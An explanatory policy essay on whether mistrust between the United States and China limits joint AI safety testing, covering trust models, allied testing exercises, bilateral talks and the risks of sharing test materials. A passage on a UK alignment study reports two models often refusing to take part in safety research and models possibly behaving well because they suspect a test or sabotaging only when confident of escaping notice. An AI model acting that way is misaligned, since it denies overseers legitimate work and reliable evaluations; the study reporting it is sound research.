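# Does mistrust between states limit joint AI safety testing and common standards?

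## What do mistrust, joint testing and a reachable outcome mean?

In joint AI safety testing, two or more states coordinate, share or jointly run safety tests of AI models. It often goes together with work on common standards, which are agreed specifications that developers or testers in several countries follow, by choice or by law. Governments have reasons to want both, since companies develop and sell advanced AI across borders and a dangerous model from one country can do harm in another. They also have reasons to hold back, since a foreign state can learn from a safety test how capable a model is, where it is weak and how to get better performance out of it.

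Allies have a standing forum for this work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), established in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University, 2026). Mistrust is the obvious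 explanation for the difference, but "mistrust" and "joint testing" each cover several things, so we need to define them before we can judge that explanation.

### Safety tests

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a mainly Chinese group wrote, defines a safety evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts. The allied network's guidance for testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), defines an evaluation more practically as a set of tasks that testers present to a model. The test protocol is the written procedure for those tasks. It specifies which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score and report its responses.

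Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Testers first define the skill they want to measure, then assemble tasks. These may be questions about how to conduct an attack, with an answer key, or practical exercises for an AI agent (a system that plans, uses tools and carries out tasks) in an isolated computing environment. Testers then adjust prompts and settings to draw out what the model can do, a step called capability elicitation. If they skip it, they may underestimate the model. The score also needs a margin of error. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on its parent ministry's site, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

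An alignment test instead checks whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model can have a dangerous skill and no tendency to use it, so testers look at how it behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers cast each model as a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes the same model that was being tested. Every scenario gave the model a chance to do the job badly on purpose.

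Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of those and judged every one a false alarm. Two of the models did often openly refuse to take part in safety research. A known weakness of the result is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. Souly and colleagues also accept that their scenarios could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping notice.

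### Forms of joint testing, from least to most exposing

States can work together on such tests in six ways, listed here from least to most exposing. They can agree on common terms, write a shared protocol, run parallel tests at home, exchange results, exchange test materials, or give each other access to their models.

States reveal almost nothing by agreeing on common terms, and rivals already work on them. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua centre have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and experts on each side write their own glossary to show the other what they mean. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Definitions can differ widely. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial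 intelligence terms* (2024) defines a catastrophic risk as one of permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population, or of an event that makes at least half its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks in a single category and sets no numerical threshold. If two governments promised to test for "catastrophic risk", one using the Brookings definition and the other using the conference's, they would be committing to different things.

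A shared protocol goes further, because the parties have to agree on how to test. The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026, for example, recommends scoring every model by the same criteria but allows testers some freedom over prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. It does not cover alignment tests like the British ones, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or most of what is specific to agents. Writing such a protocol need not reveal secrets, because it records what all parties already know.

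In parallel testing, each state runs the agreed procedure on its own premises, and the partners compare how it went. The allied network began this way with a pilot in November 2024. According to NIST, the US standards institute, members documented their methods, tested the model on two software platforms (Inspect, from the UK, and Moonshot, from Singapore) and discussed how differences in method affected the findings. They therefore exchanged some results too.

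When states exchange test results, each learns what the other's tests found a model can do and where it fails. Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests in the network's third exercise, which also covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The other members received findings they had not produced. A shared percentage reveals little, but a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards is close to instructions for attacking it.

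Test materials are more sensitive than most results. A question set on weapons or cyberattacks may contain correct answers, so the Canadian institute would restrict it to vetted recipients with a legitimate need. Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak, because developers may train later models on them, which makes those models' scores unreliable. ISED therefore recommends describing how testers built and checked a sensitive dataset without sharing its contents.

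Access to models exposes the most, and it comes in degrees. A tester may use a model through an ordinary interface, see its reasoning or, with the most access, hold its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The British testers had a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Close access is risky for both sides, because a visitor could tamper with the model and a host could tamper with the visitor's testing tools.

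This order holds best when the tests cover the same subject. A full exchange of materials on biased answers would probably expose less than a short summary of results on cyberattacks. Proposals for sharing therefore tend to go by category of information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information held by the British and American institutes into categories to share with the network, to withhold, and to decide case by case.

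Related terms describe how closely the parties work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed shared aims for AI without setting up any joint work. "Collaboration" means pursuing a goal jointly, as the American and British institutes did when they tested a model together. "Cooperation" covers both. Bucknall and colleagues note that usage varies between fields. Game theorists use "cooperate" more narrowly, for one of the moves open to a player.

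### Two kinds of trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as a belief that the other side is willing to return cooperation, and mistrust as a belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation. Van Milders quotes this wording in *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* (2012). This kind of trust can be called "trust in motives" because it concerns what the other side wants. Trust in conduct is a state's estimate of the probability that the other side will cooperate, whatever it wants. Mistrust is a low level of either kind of trust.

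Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state can expect proper conduct from another state whose motives it doubts. Members may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, and a host country may well believe that its visitor would like to photograph more than the rules allow. But the treaty limits the resolution of the sensors, and it lets the host inspect the visitor's aircraft before take-off or supply the aircraft itself.

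A small formula makes the relation exact. Let m be the probability that the rival prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. Let a be the chance that a rival of this well-meaning kind cooperates, and b the chance that an exploitative one does. Trust in conduct is then

c = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Suppose the host sees only a 20% chance that its visitor means well (m = 0.2), and expects a well-meaning visitor to cooperate 95% of the time (a = 0.95). If inspection makes cheating hard, so that even an exploitative visitor would cooperate 90% of the time (b = 0.9), the overall chance of cooperation is 91% (c = 0.91). Without inspection, b might fall to 0.1, and c would fall to 0.27. The chance of cooperation can be just as low between states that think well of each other. If m is 0.9, but a well-meaning rival fears exploitation and cooperates only 30% of the time, and an exploitative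 one never does, c is again 0.27. A government therefore cannot tell from a low expectation of cooperation alone whether the problem is bad motives or fear.

Neither kind of trust is the same as cooperation, though researchers often measure trust by counting cooperative moves. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses an outcome with one of its causes, and propose measuring trust by how far a player stops checking on its partner. By that measure, the Open Skies host shows very little trust, since it inspects the aircraft. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the absence of checks part of the definition, which is awkward when the question is whether checks can replace trust.

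### Three objects of mistrust

It also matters what a state mistrusts about its rival. One concern is the rival's intentions, which may be to reach a working arrangement or to take what it can and give nothing back.

A state may also doubt the results that another state reports. These can be misleading even when nobody lies. Testers will get a low score from a dangerous model if they put little effort into elicitation, or if they unknowingly run a faulty or degraded copy of it, a problem that the NAAIMES guidance also covers. A government that receives a reassuring score from abroad therefore has to ask whether the score is honest and whether the testing was done well. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on verifiable audits, whose reported results an outsider can confirm.

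Finally, a state may mistrust how a rival will use what it learns. Elicitation is the clearest case, because a technique for measuring a model's ability can also increase it. For example, instructing language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer who wants that skill a way to track progress.

These worries can occur separately. A state may be certain that its rival reports truthfully and still refuse to hand over a test, because proof that a score is correct doesn't limit what the rival can do with the questions. It may also trust its rival's intentions but doubt that the rival's testers are competent.

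### Payoffs, equilibria and reachable outcomes

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models have players, here two states, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each result. A larger number means that the player prefers that result, not necessarily that it brings more money or power.

Suppose states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to share their test results. The payoffs below use Perret and colleagues' scale, with A's payoff first in each cell. T is the payoff to a state that withholds its results while the other shares.

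| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1, 1 | −1, T |
| A withholds | T, −1 | 0, 0 |

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If T is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When both states share, either can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by withholding, so mutual sharing is not an equilibrium. Mutual withholding is an equilibrium, because a state that started sharing alone would drop from 0 to −1. Both states then get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared. If T is 0.5, the game is a trust dilemma, and mutual sharing and mutual withholding are both equilibria. Which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

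In the table, A's trust in B's motives is its belief that B's T is below 1. A's trust in B's conduct is the probability A assigns to B choosing "shares".

Mutual sharing is an available outcome in both versions because the states could bring it about if both chose to. A reachable outcome is an available one that they would also choose and keep to, given their incentives and beliefs. In a single round of play, mutual sharing is not reachable when T is 1.5. When T is 0.5, it is reachable only if the states expect each other to share. Repeated dealings may change whether it is reachable. In *International Relations Theory*, a textbook on the game-theoretic approach, Kydd writes that states with no authority above them can rely on each other only for what they want to do anyway or can enforce by threats of punishment. A state that expects its partner to stop sharing after one betrayal may decide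 that the extra 0.5 is not worth it.

All this assumes that states choose rationally, by weighing consequences. Kydd considers this assumption plainly false as a description, though perhaps close enough for some purposes. One common departure from it affects whether states can reach a cooperative outcome. According to *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, which draws on social psychology, states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misjudge the other side's motives. In the table, such states have a T of 0.5 but believe their rival has a T of 1.5, so they withhold.

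## How far has joint testing got, and is mistrust what holds it back?

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the allied network ran three joint exercises in which members tested the same models, compared results and shared some test materials. The United States and China had announced nothing comparable by early December 2026. They had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, and the American side expected to exchange testing practices. Mistrust probably explains part of the gap, but other obstacles would slow joint testing even between friendly governments, and some have slowed it within the allied network.

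### The allied network's exercises

Members gave the network its present name, which emphasizes measurement, in December 2025. The name suits the exercises, which members used mainly to learn how to test models and only secondarily to judge particular models. The European Commission lists where and when the exercises took place.

| | November 2024, San Francisco | February 2025, Paris | July 2025, Vancouver |
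|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General knowledge, invented facts, multilingual ability | Safety in different languages | Agents: leaks and fraud; cyberattacks |
| Models tested | One | Two | Four |
| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine, for leaks and fraud |
| United States among the named participants | Yes | No | No |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot. According to NIST, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Anyone could download it, so the test didn't require a company to grant access or a government to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

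The second exercise examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. According to the network's report, both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of automated graders varied with the language and the type of harm. Few institutes could have done this alone, because people had to check the graders' work in every language, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu.

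Members tested agents in the third exercise, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes as the largest the network had run. It had two strands, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That strand used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools for the agents. France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, and six countries translated the material and marked the responses in their own languages.

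The two agents in this strand often behaved unsafely. In English, they passed about 40% of the tests. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation. This comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. Two other models, acting as graders, disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages.

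The UK led the cybersecurity strand. Testers ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, public collections of hacking exercises. They began with identical settings of ten attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. The models also ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated what they could do.

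UK AISI says the aim was to understand methodological problems, because agent testing was still "nascent". Members had learned from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The allies therefore exposed rather little to each other. They used public hacking exercises, replaced the models' names with code letters in the published results and relied heavily on open-weight models. The new test materials they shared concerned fraud and leaks, which are much less sensitive than weapons. Some allies have cooperated more closely outside these joint exercises. The American and British institutes, for instance, tested a model together.

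The United States helped to lead the pilot, but public lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not name it. UK AISI introduces its list for the third exercise with the word "including", so that list may be incomplete. However, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, also covers the third exercise and does not name the United States. The Australian page on the second exercise does not name it either. Most likely, American testers had no substantial part in either exercise. None of these sources gives a reason, but the second exercise came a few weeks after a change of administration in Washington, which may be part of the reason.

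### What the United States and China have done

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to their separate accounts, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments announced no joint work. That November, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not set up any test or any way for one side to check the other.

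The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI without giving a date, but the American government had not made a similar announcement when the Washington think tank CSIS published its analysis a week later. That analysis, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, infers from Trump's remarks that, on AI and chips, the leaders discussed little beyond working together on safety standards. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

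Chinese and American officials discussed AI again on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

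Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use this term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" instead. Stan points out that the White House also did not define an incident.

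The channel still had no published rules in mid-November. Neither government had explained who would staff it, what each side had to report or how the other should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

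The closest thing to a plan for joint testing came in a speech on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean comparing methods, but Bessent did not propose exchanging results or test questions, or letting either side examine the other's models. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a topic.

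Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview, including his remarks on chips and trade, but does not mention an exchange of testing practices.

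It is also unclear whether officials held the November round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

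The table sets both records against the six forms of joint testing, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Form of joint testing | Allied network | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Yes | Unofficial glossaries |
| Shared protocol | Yes | None announced; Washington expected to exchange practices |
| Parallel tests | Yes | None announced |
| Exchange of results | Yes | None announced |
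| Exchange of test materials | Some, on fraud and leaks | None announced |
| Access to models | No special access reported | None announced |

### What each side blames

American officials complain most about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the ability of the other company's model at a fraction of the cost. According to CSIS, three major American developers have reported such attacks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. A tester also sends a model many questions and records the answers, so a government that believes this accusation will worry about what else a Chinese tester might do with access to an American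 model.

Cyberattacks add to American suspicion. According to CSIS, there has been strong evidence since 2023 that Chinese state hackers have gained footholds in American energy, water and communications networks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that China-affiliated actors had used AI to do most of the work in a spying campaign aimed at 30 organisations. The US government has also acted against Chinese models. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that, shortly before a conference in China in November 2026, it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems.

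China says the United States is trying to hold it back and using security as the reason. It accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". The main evidence for this view is the US export rules, which keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. CSIS confirms that restricting computing power limits China's ability to train the most advanced models independently. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

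American calls for safety cooperation can look like part of the same policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China, and also for keeping the chip restrictions to slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China, too, complains about hacking. After the May summit, Trump told reporters that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too".

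Both accounts rest on real events, and each serves the government that gives it. American companies have reported distillation, and American rules do restrict chips. The American government describes its chip controls as a defence, while the Chinese government describes them as containment and rejects the American explanation of how Chinese companies got ahead.

A US concession also did little to help. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, one level below its best, but by May 2026 Nvidia had reportedly shipped none because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders were still few, as China tried to build its own supply of chips. A government that expects its supplier to cut it off has good reason to build its own supply, although it might also want a domestic chip industry for its own sake.

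Each side therefore plainly mistrusts the other's motives, but the evidence that this has blocked joint testing is indirect. None of these statements describes a government refusing a joint test out of suspicion. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the two countries could start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. He also warns that distrust could hinder progress, which is an informed forecast about a process that has barely begun.

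### Explanations other than mistrust

A government may refuse to cooperate simply because it wants to stay ahead. In the sharing game described earlier, such a government has a T greater than 1, so it will withhold its results even if it is certain that its rival would share. The rival would be right to mistrust it, and removing that mistrust would not produce cooperation.

There is good evidence that the American government wants to keep its lead in AI. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But this is better evidence about regulation than about joint testing. Less than two months later, his Treasury Secretary expected to exchange testing practices with China.

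The wish to lead is also hard to separate from mistrust. In the CNBC interview, Bessent argued that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that wants the lead for that reason might care less about it if it trusted China more, but someone who wants it for profit or prestige would want it whatever China did.

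Company secrecy matters because governments do not own most of these models. American developers keep the design of most of their leading models secret, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China even though both call for cooperation with China on safety. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so American testers can download and examine these without permission. In terms of access to models, the US government therefore has less to gain from an exchange than the Chinese government does.

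Secrecy can't be the only thing holding back joint testing, because the allies avoided that problem by testing open-weight models. The United States and China could repeat the November 2024 pilot on a published model, with public test questions, without any company having to reveal anything.

The United States also objects to global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The American objection covers rules agreed with friendly countries as well as with China, so the government could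 hold it even if it trusted every partner completely. It might help explain why the United States is not listed as a participant in two allied exercises, although that is a guess.

But exchanging test methods does not create a global rule, and Kratsios said in the same post that the United States was committed to dialogue. The objection would matter more if the talks moved on to what developers must do before release, as Abiri proposes. He writes that an idea that is already American policy stands in the way of that discussion.

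Immature testing methods hold back joint testing between allies as well as between rivals. In the July 2025 exercise, the allies were still working out how many attempts to allow, how far to trust automated graders and what to do about faulty test environments. Institutes that haven't settled such questions can't yet produce comparable scores.

Mistrust also does more damage when the science of testing is immature. Suppose Chinese testers report that a model is poor at hacking, and American testers then find that it is good. Allies would naturally start by comparing settings and looking for bugs, while rivals may each suspect the other of arranging the result. Better methods would let testers rule out innocent causes and make deception easier to detect. This is a reason to work on methods together, as the allies did.

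A more mundane obstacle is that trade officials have been running the talks between the United States and China. Institutes whose staff test models for a living ran the allies' exercises, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng were also negotiating tariffs and other trade disputes. When the same officials handle both, a dispute over chips could easily stall discussions about testing. But officials this senior can make commitments that a testing institute can't.

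These explanations apply to different forms of joint testing. Mistrust, secrecy and the wish to lead each give a state enough reason to refuse tests that require it to hand over sensitive questions or open its models to the other side. Observers can't tell which reason is decisive, because any one of them would be enough. A shared protocol or a parallel test on a published model would reveal little, so fear of what the rival might learn is a weak explanation for the absence of either. A late start, low political priority and American wariness of anything resembling global rules are more plausible explanations, and suspicion that the other side would use the exercise for propaganda may also contribute.

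### Why the comparison with allies is hard to interpret

Trust is higher within the allied network than between the US and China, and the allies have done more joint testing. But this comparison doesn't show that trust made the difference, because the two cases also differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

Most members of the network have no company competing for the lead in AI, so they have little to lose by sharing what they know. Several are military allies and already exchange secrets with one another. The members also set up offices for this work and chose to join a network devoted to it. Any of these factors could have led to joint exercises without unusually high trust, and nobody has measured how much the members trust one another.

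The differences within the network don't show whether mistrust holds back joint testing either. The member with the most valuable AI industry, the United States, appears in only one of the three lists of participants. This could be because states with more to protect share less, even among friends, but it could equally be because a new administration lost interest. Joint work by the American and British institutes shows that two friendly governments can go further, but Britain is not trying to overtake the United States in AI, and testers could examine unreleased models only because the developers agreed.

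A cleaner comparison would involve two friendly countries that compete for the lead in AI, or two hostile ones that don't. Such pairs are hard to find because most leading developers are in the United States and China.

The US-China talks may provide better evidence, because following one pair of countries over time removes many of these differences. If the two governments exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, but then refuse to share sensitive questions or results, fear of what the other side would learn becomes a more convincing explanation. If they do not exchange even the practices, which would reveal little, something else is more likely the reason.

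## What does a state risk by testing with a rival?

Fear of what a rival might learn is a good reason to refuse a joint test only if the rival would learn something useful. That depends on what the two states test and what they share. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical AI safety research in general: cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

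### How each risk arises

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and this capability spillover can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes models better behaved, but also more useful for whatever their owners want to do. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that discoveries about how models work internally have in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer.

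Spillover from joint testing would mostly be indirect. If two states published a difficult hacking test, developers around the world might train their models to score well on it. Bucknall and colleagues call this "benchmark-chasing" and note that it could do some good if the test measured safety.

A state that leads in AI also risks its rival gaining more from joint testing than it does. Suppose American testers find a way to set up an agent so that it completes twice as many hacking tasks. If they explain the method to Chinese testers, Chinese models may improve at once while American models stay where they were. Sharing the tasks could also help the rival, because developers can use them to train models in the skill they measure. Even a joint discovery may help one side more. For example, a more efficient design is worth most to developers short of computing power, such as Chinese companies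 under American export controls.

Some tests would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, testers need a realistic copy of the grid's control systems, and a foreign partner could study that copy to learn how the real ones work. A state may also reveal how capable its models are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, warns that if a developer starts testing for a dangerous skill, outsiders may conclude that its models could have that skill. A rival that knows more about a state's AI can target its weak points, or act more boldly because it is more certain of what it faces.

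Lastly, a hostile partner could use the cooperation to do damage. Visiting testers with accounts on the host's computers might leave a backdoor, a hidden way back in. If two states jointly wrote software to check whether each was keeping an agreement, one could build in a flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

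### Which kinds of work are riskier

Bucknall and colleagues rated the four risks for four areas of work. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are the tests themselves.

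| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

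They consider verification research and protocols "less-challenging" because the partners can mostly rely on what they all already know. They can write a protocol without access to anyone's model, although states sometimes use standards bodies to advance their own interests. In verification research, the partners can agree in advance which claims to check, but the work still carries some risk. Designing a device that monitors chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how the owner protects the building.

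Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid the other two areas. Rivals could test for something harmless, such as whether a model invents facts, or study why test scores are unreliable. They could also improve general testing software like the British and Singaporean platforms that the allied network used. Shared computers have an advantage, because a partner who misuses them is easier to catch. The differences in the table are small. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluations are one step worse than verification research on three risks and equal on the fourth.

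The ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues call them a "preliminary assessment". They did not count leaks from past joint projects or measure how much a partner's models improved, and a rating of "moderate" does not correspond to any probability or amount of damage. They also left out the benefits of cooperation, so a government cannot tell from the table whether a particular exchange is worthwhile.

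A single rating for each area also hides large differences within it. For example, evaluations include both tests for biased answers and tests for help with weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, lists "risk evaluations" among the areas where cooperation can benefit everyone, citing Bucknall and colleagues. Their ratings support this claim for less sensitive evaluations, but hardly for tests that involve weapons.

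### An example: testing for help with biological weapons

The American and Chinese governments might both want to know whether a model could help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that they exchange testing protocols and other methods for assessing risks of this kind. A full joint test would also involve the test questions, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the scores and the model itself.

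Each side learns from the protocol how the other would run the test, which might include how many attempts the model gets, whose performance to compare it with and what score would count as dangerous. This would not help anyone make a weapon, as long as the protocol leaves out the steps that specialists find hardest. A state might still refuse if it mistrusts its rival's intentions and thinks the rival wants the talks for another purpose, such as winning concessions on chips. Doubts about the rival's honesty or discretion matter less at this stage, because neither side has reported a result or handed over a secret.

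The test questions are much more sensitive, because the answer key contains solutions to practical problems in making a weapon. A state that worries about how its rival will use what it learns would therefore not share them. Sharing the questions could also make later test results less credible. A developer that had them could train its model to fail those questions but keep the rest of its knowledge, so the model would get a reassuring score and still be dangerous.

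Methods for drawing out a model's full ability can be even more sensitive, since testers may retrain the model or give it special tools. Guest and Williams think it is safer for rivals to share methods for testing whether a model can evade human control, since a state could not easily turn that ability against its rival. Even those methods might help developers build more capable agents. Guest and Williams add that a state may also want secrecy because a rival that is bad at measuring its own models' offensive skills would find it harder to plan to use them.

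A government that doubts a low score reported by another state will want to know exactly how that state's testers tried to raise it. But the other state may refuse to say, because it fears how the first government will use the method.

Scores give away less, although a high one tells the rival that a state has a model with dangerous knowledge. The bigger problem with a low score is whether to believe it. Suppose American testers think there is a 30% chance that a certain Chinese model is dangerous. Suppose also that a competent, honest test always recognises a safe model but wrongly passes a dangerous one 10% of the time. If the Chinese testers report that the model is safe and the Americans trust them completely, the Americans' estimate of the danger should fall to about 4%:

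(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

Now suppose the Americans think there is a 50% chance that the Chinese testers would report "safe" whatever they found. A dangerous model would then get a "safe" report 55% of the time, and such a report should lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only to about 19%. The Americans lose nothing by receiving the report, but they learn much less from it. Mistrust of results therefore discourages this exchange by making it less useful, while sharing questions seems dangerous when a state mistrusts how its rival will use them.

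Access to the model would remove some of these doubts, because each side could run its own secret test questions. But visitors might attempt distillation, using the model's outputs to train their own, or look for weaknesses to exploit. The host might also give them a weaker version than the one it uses.

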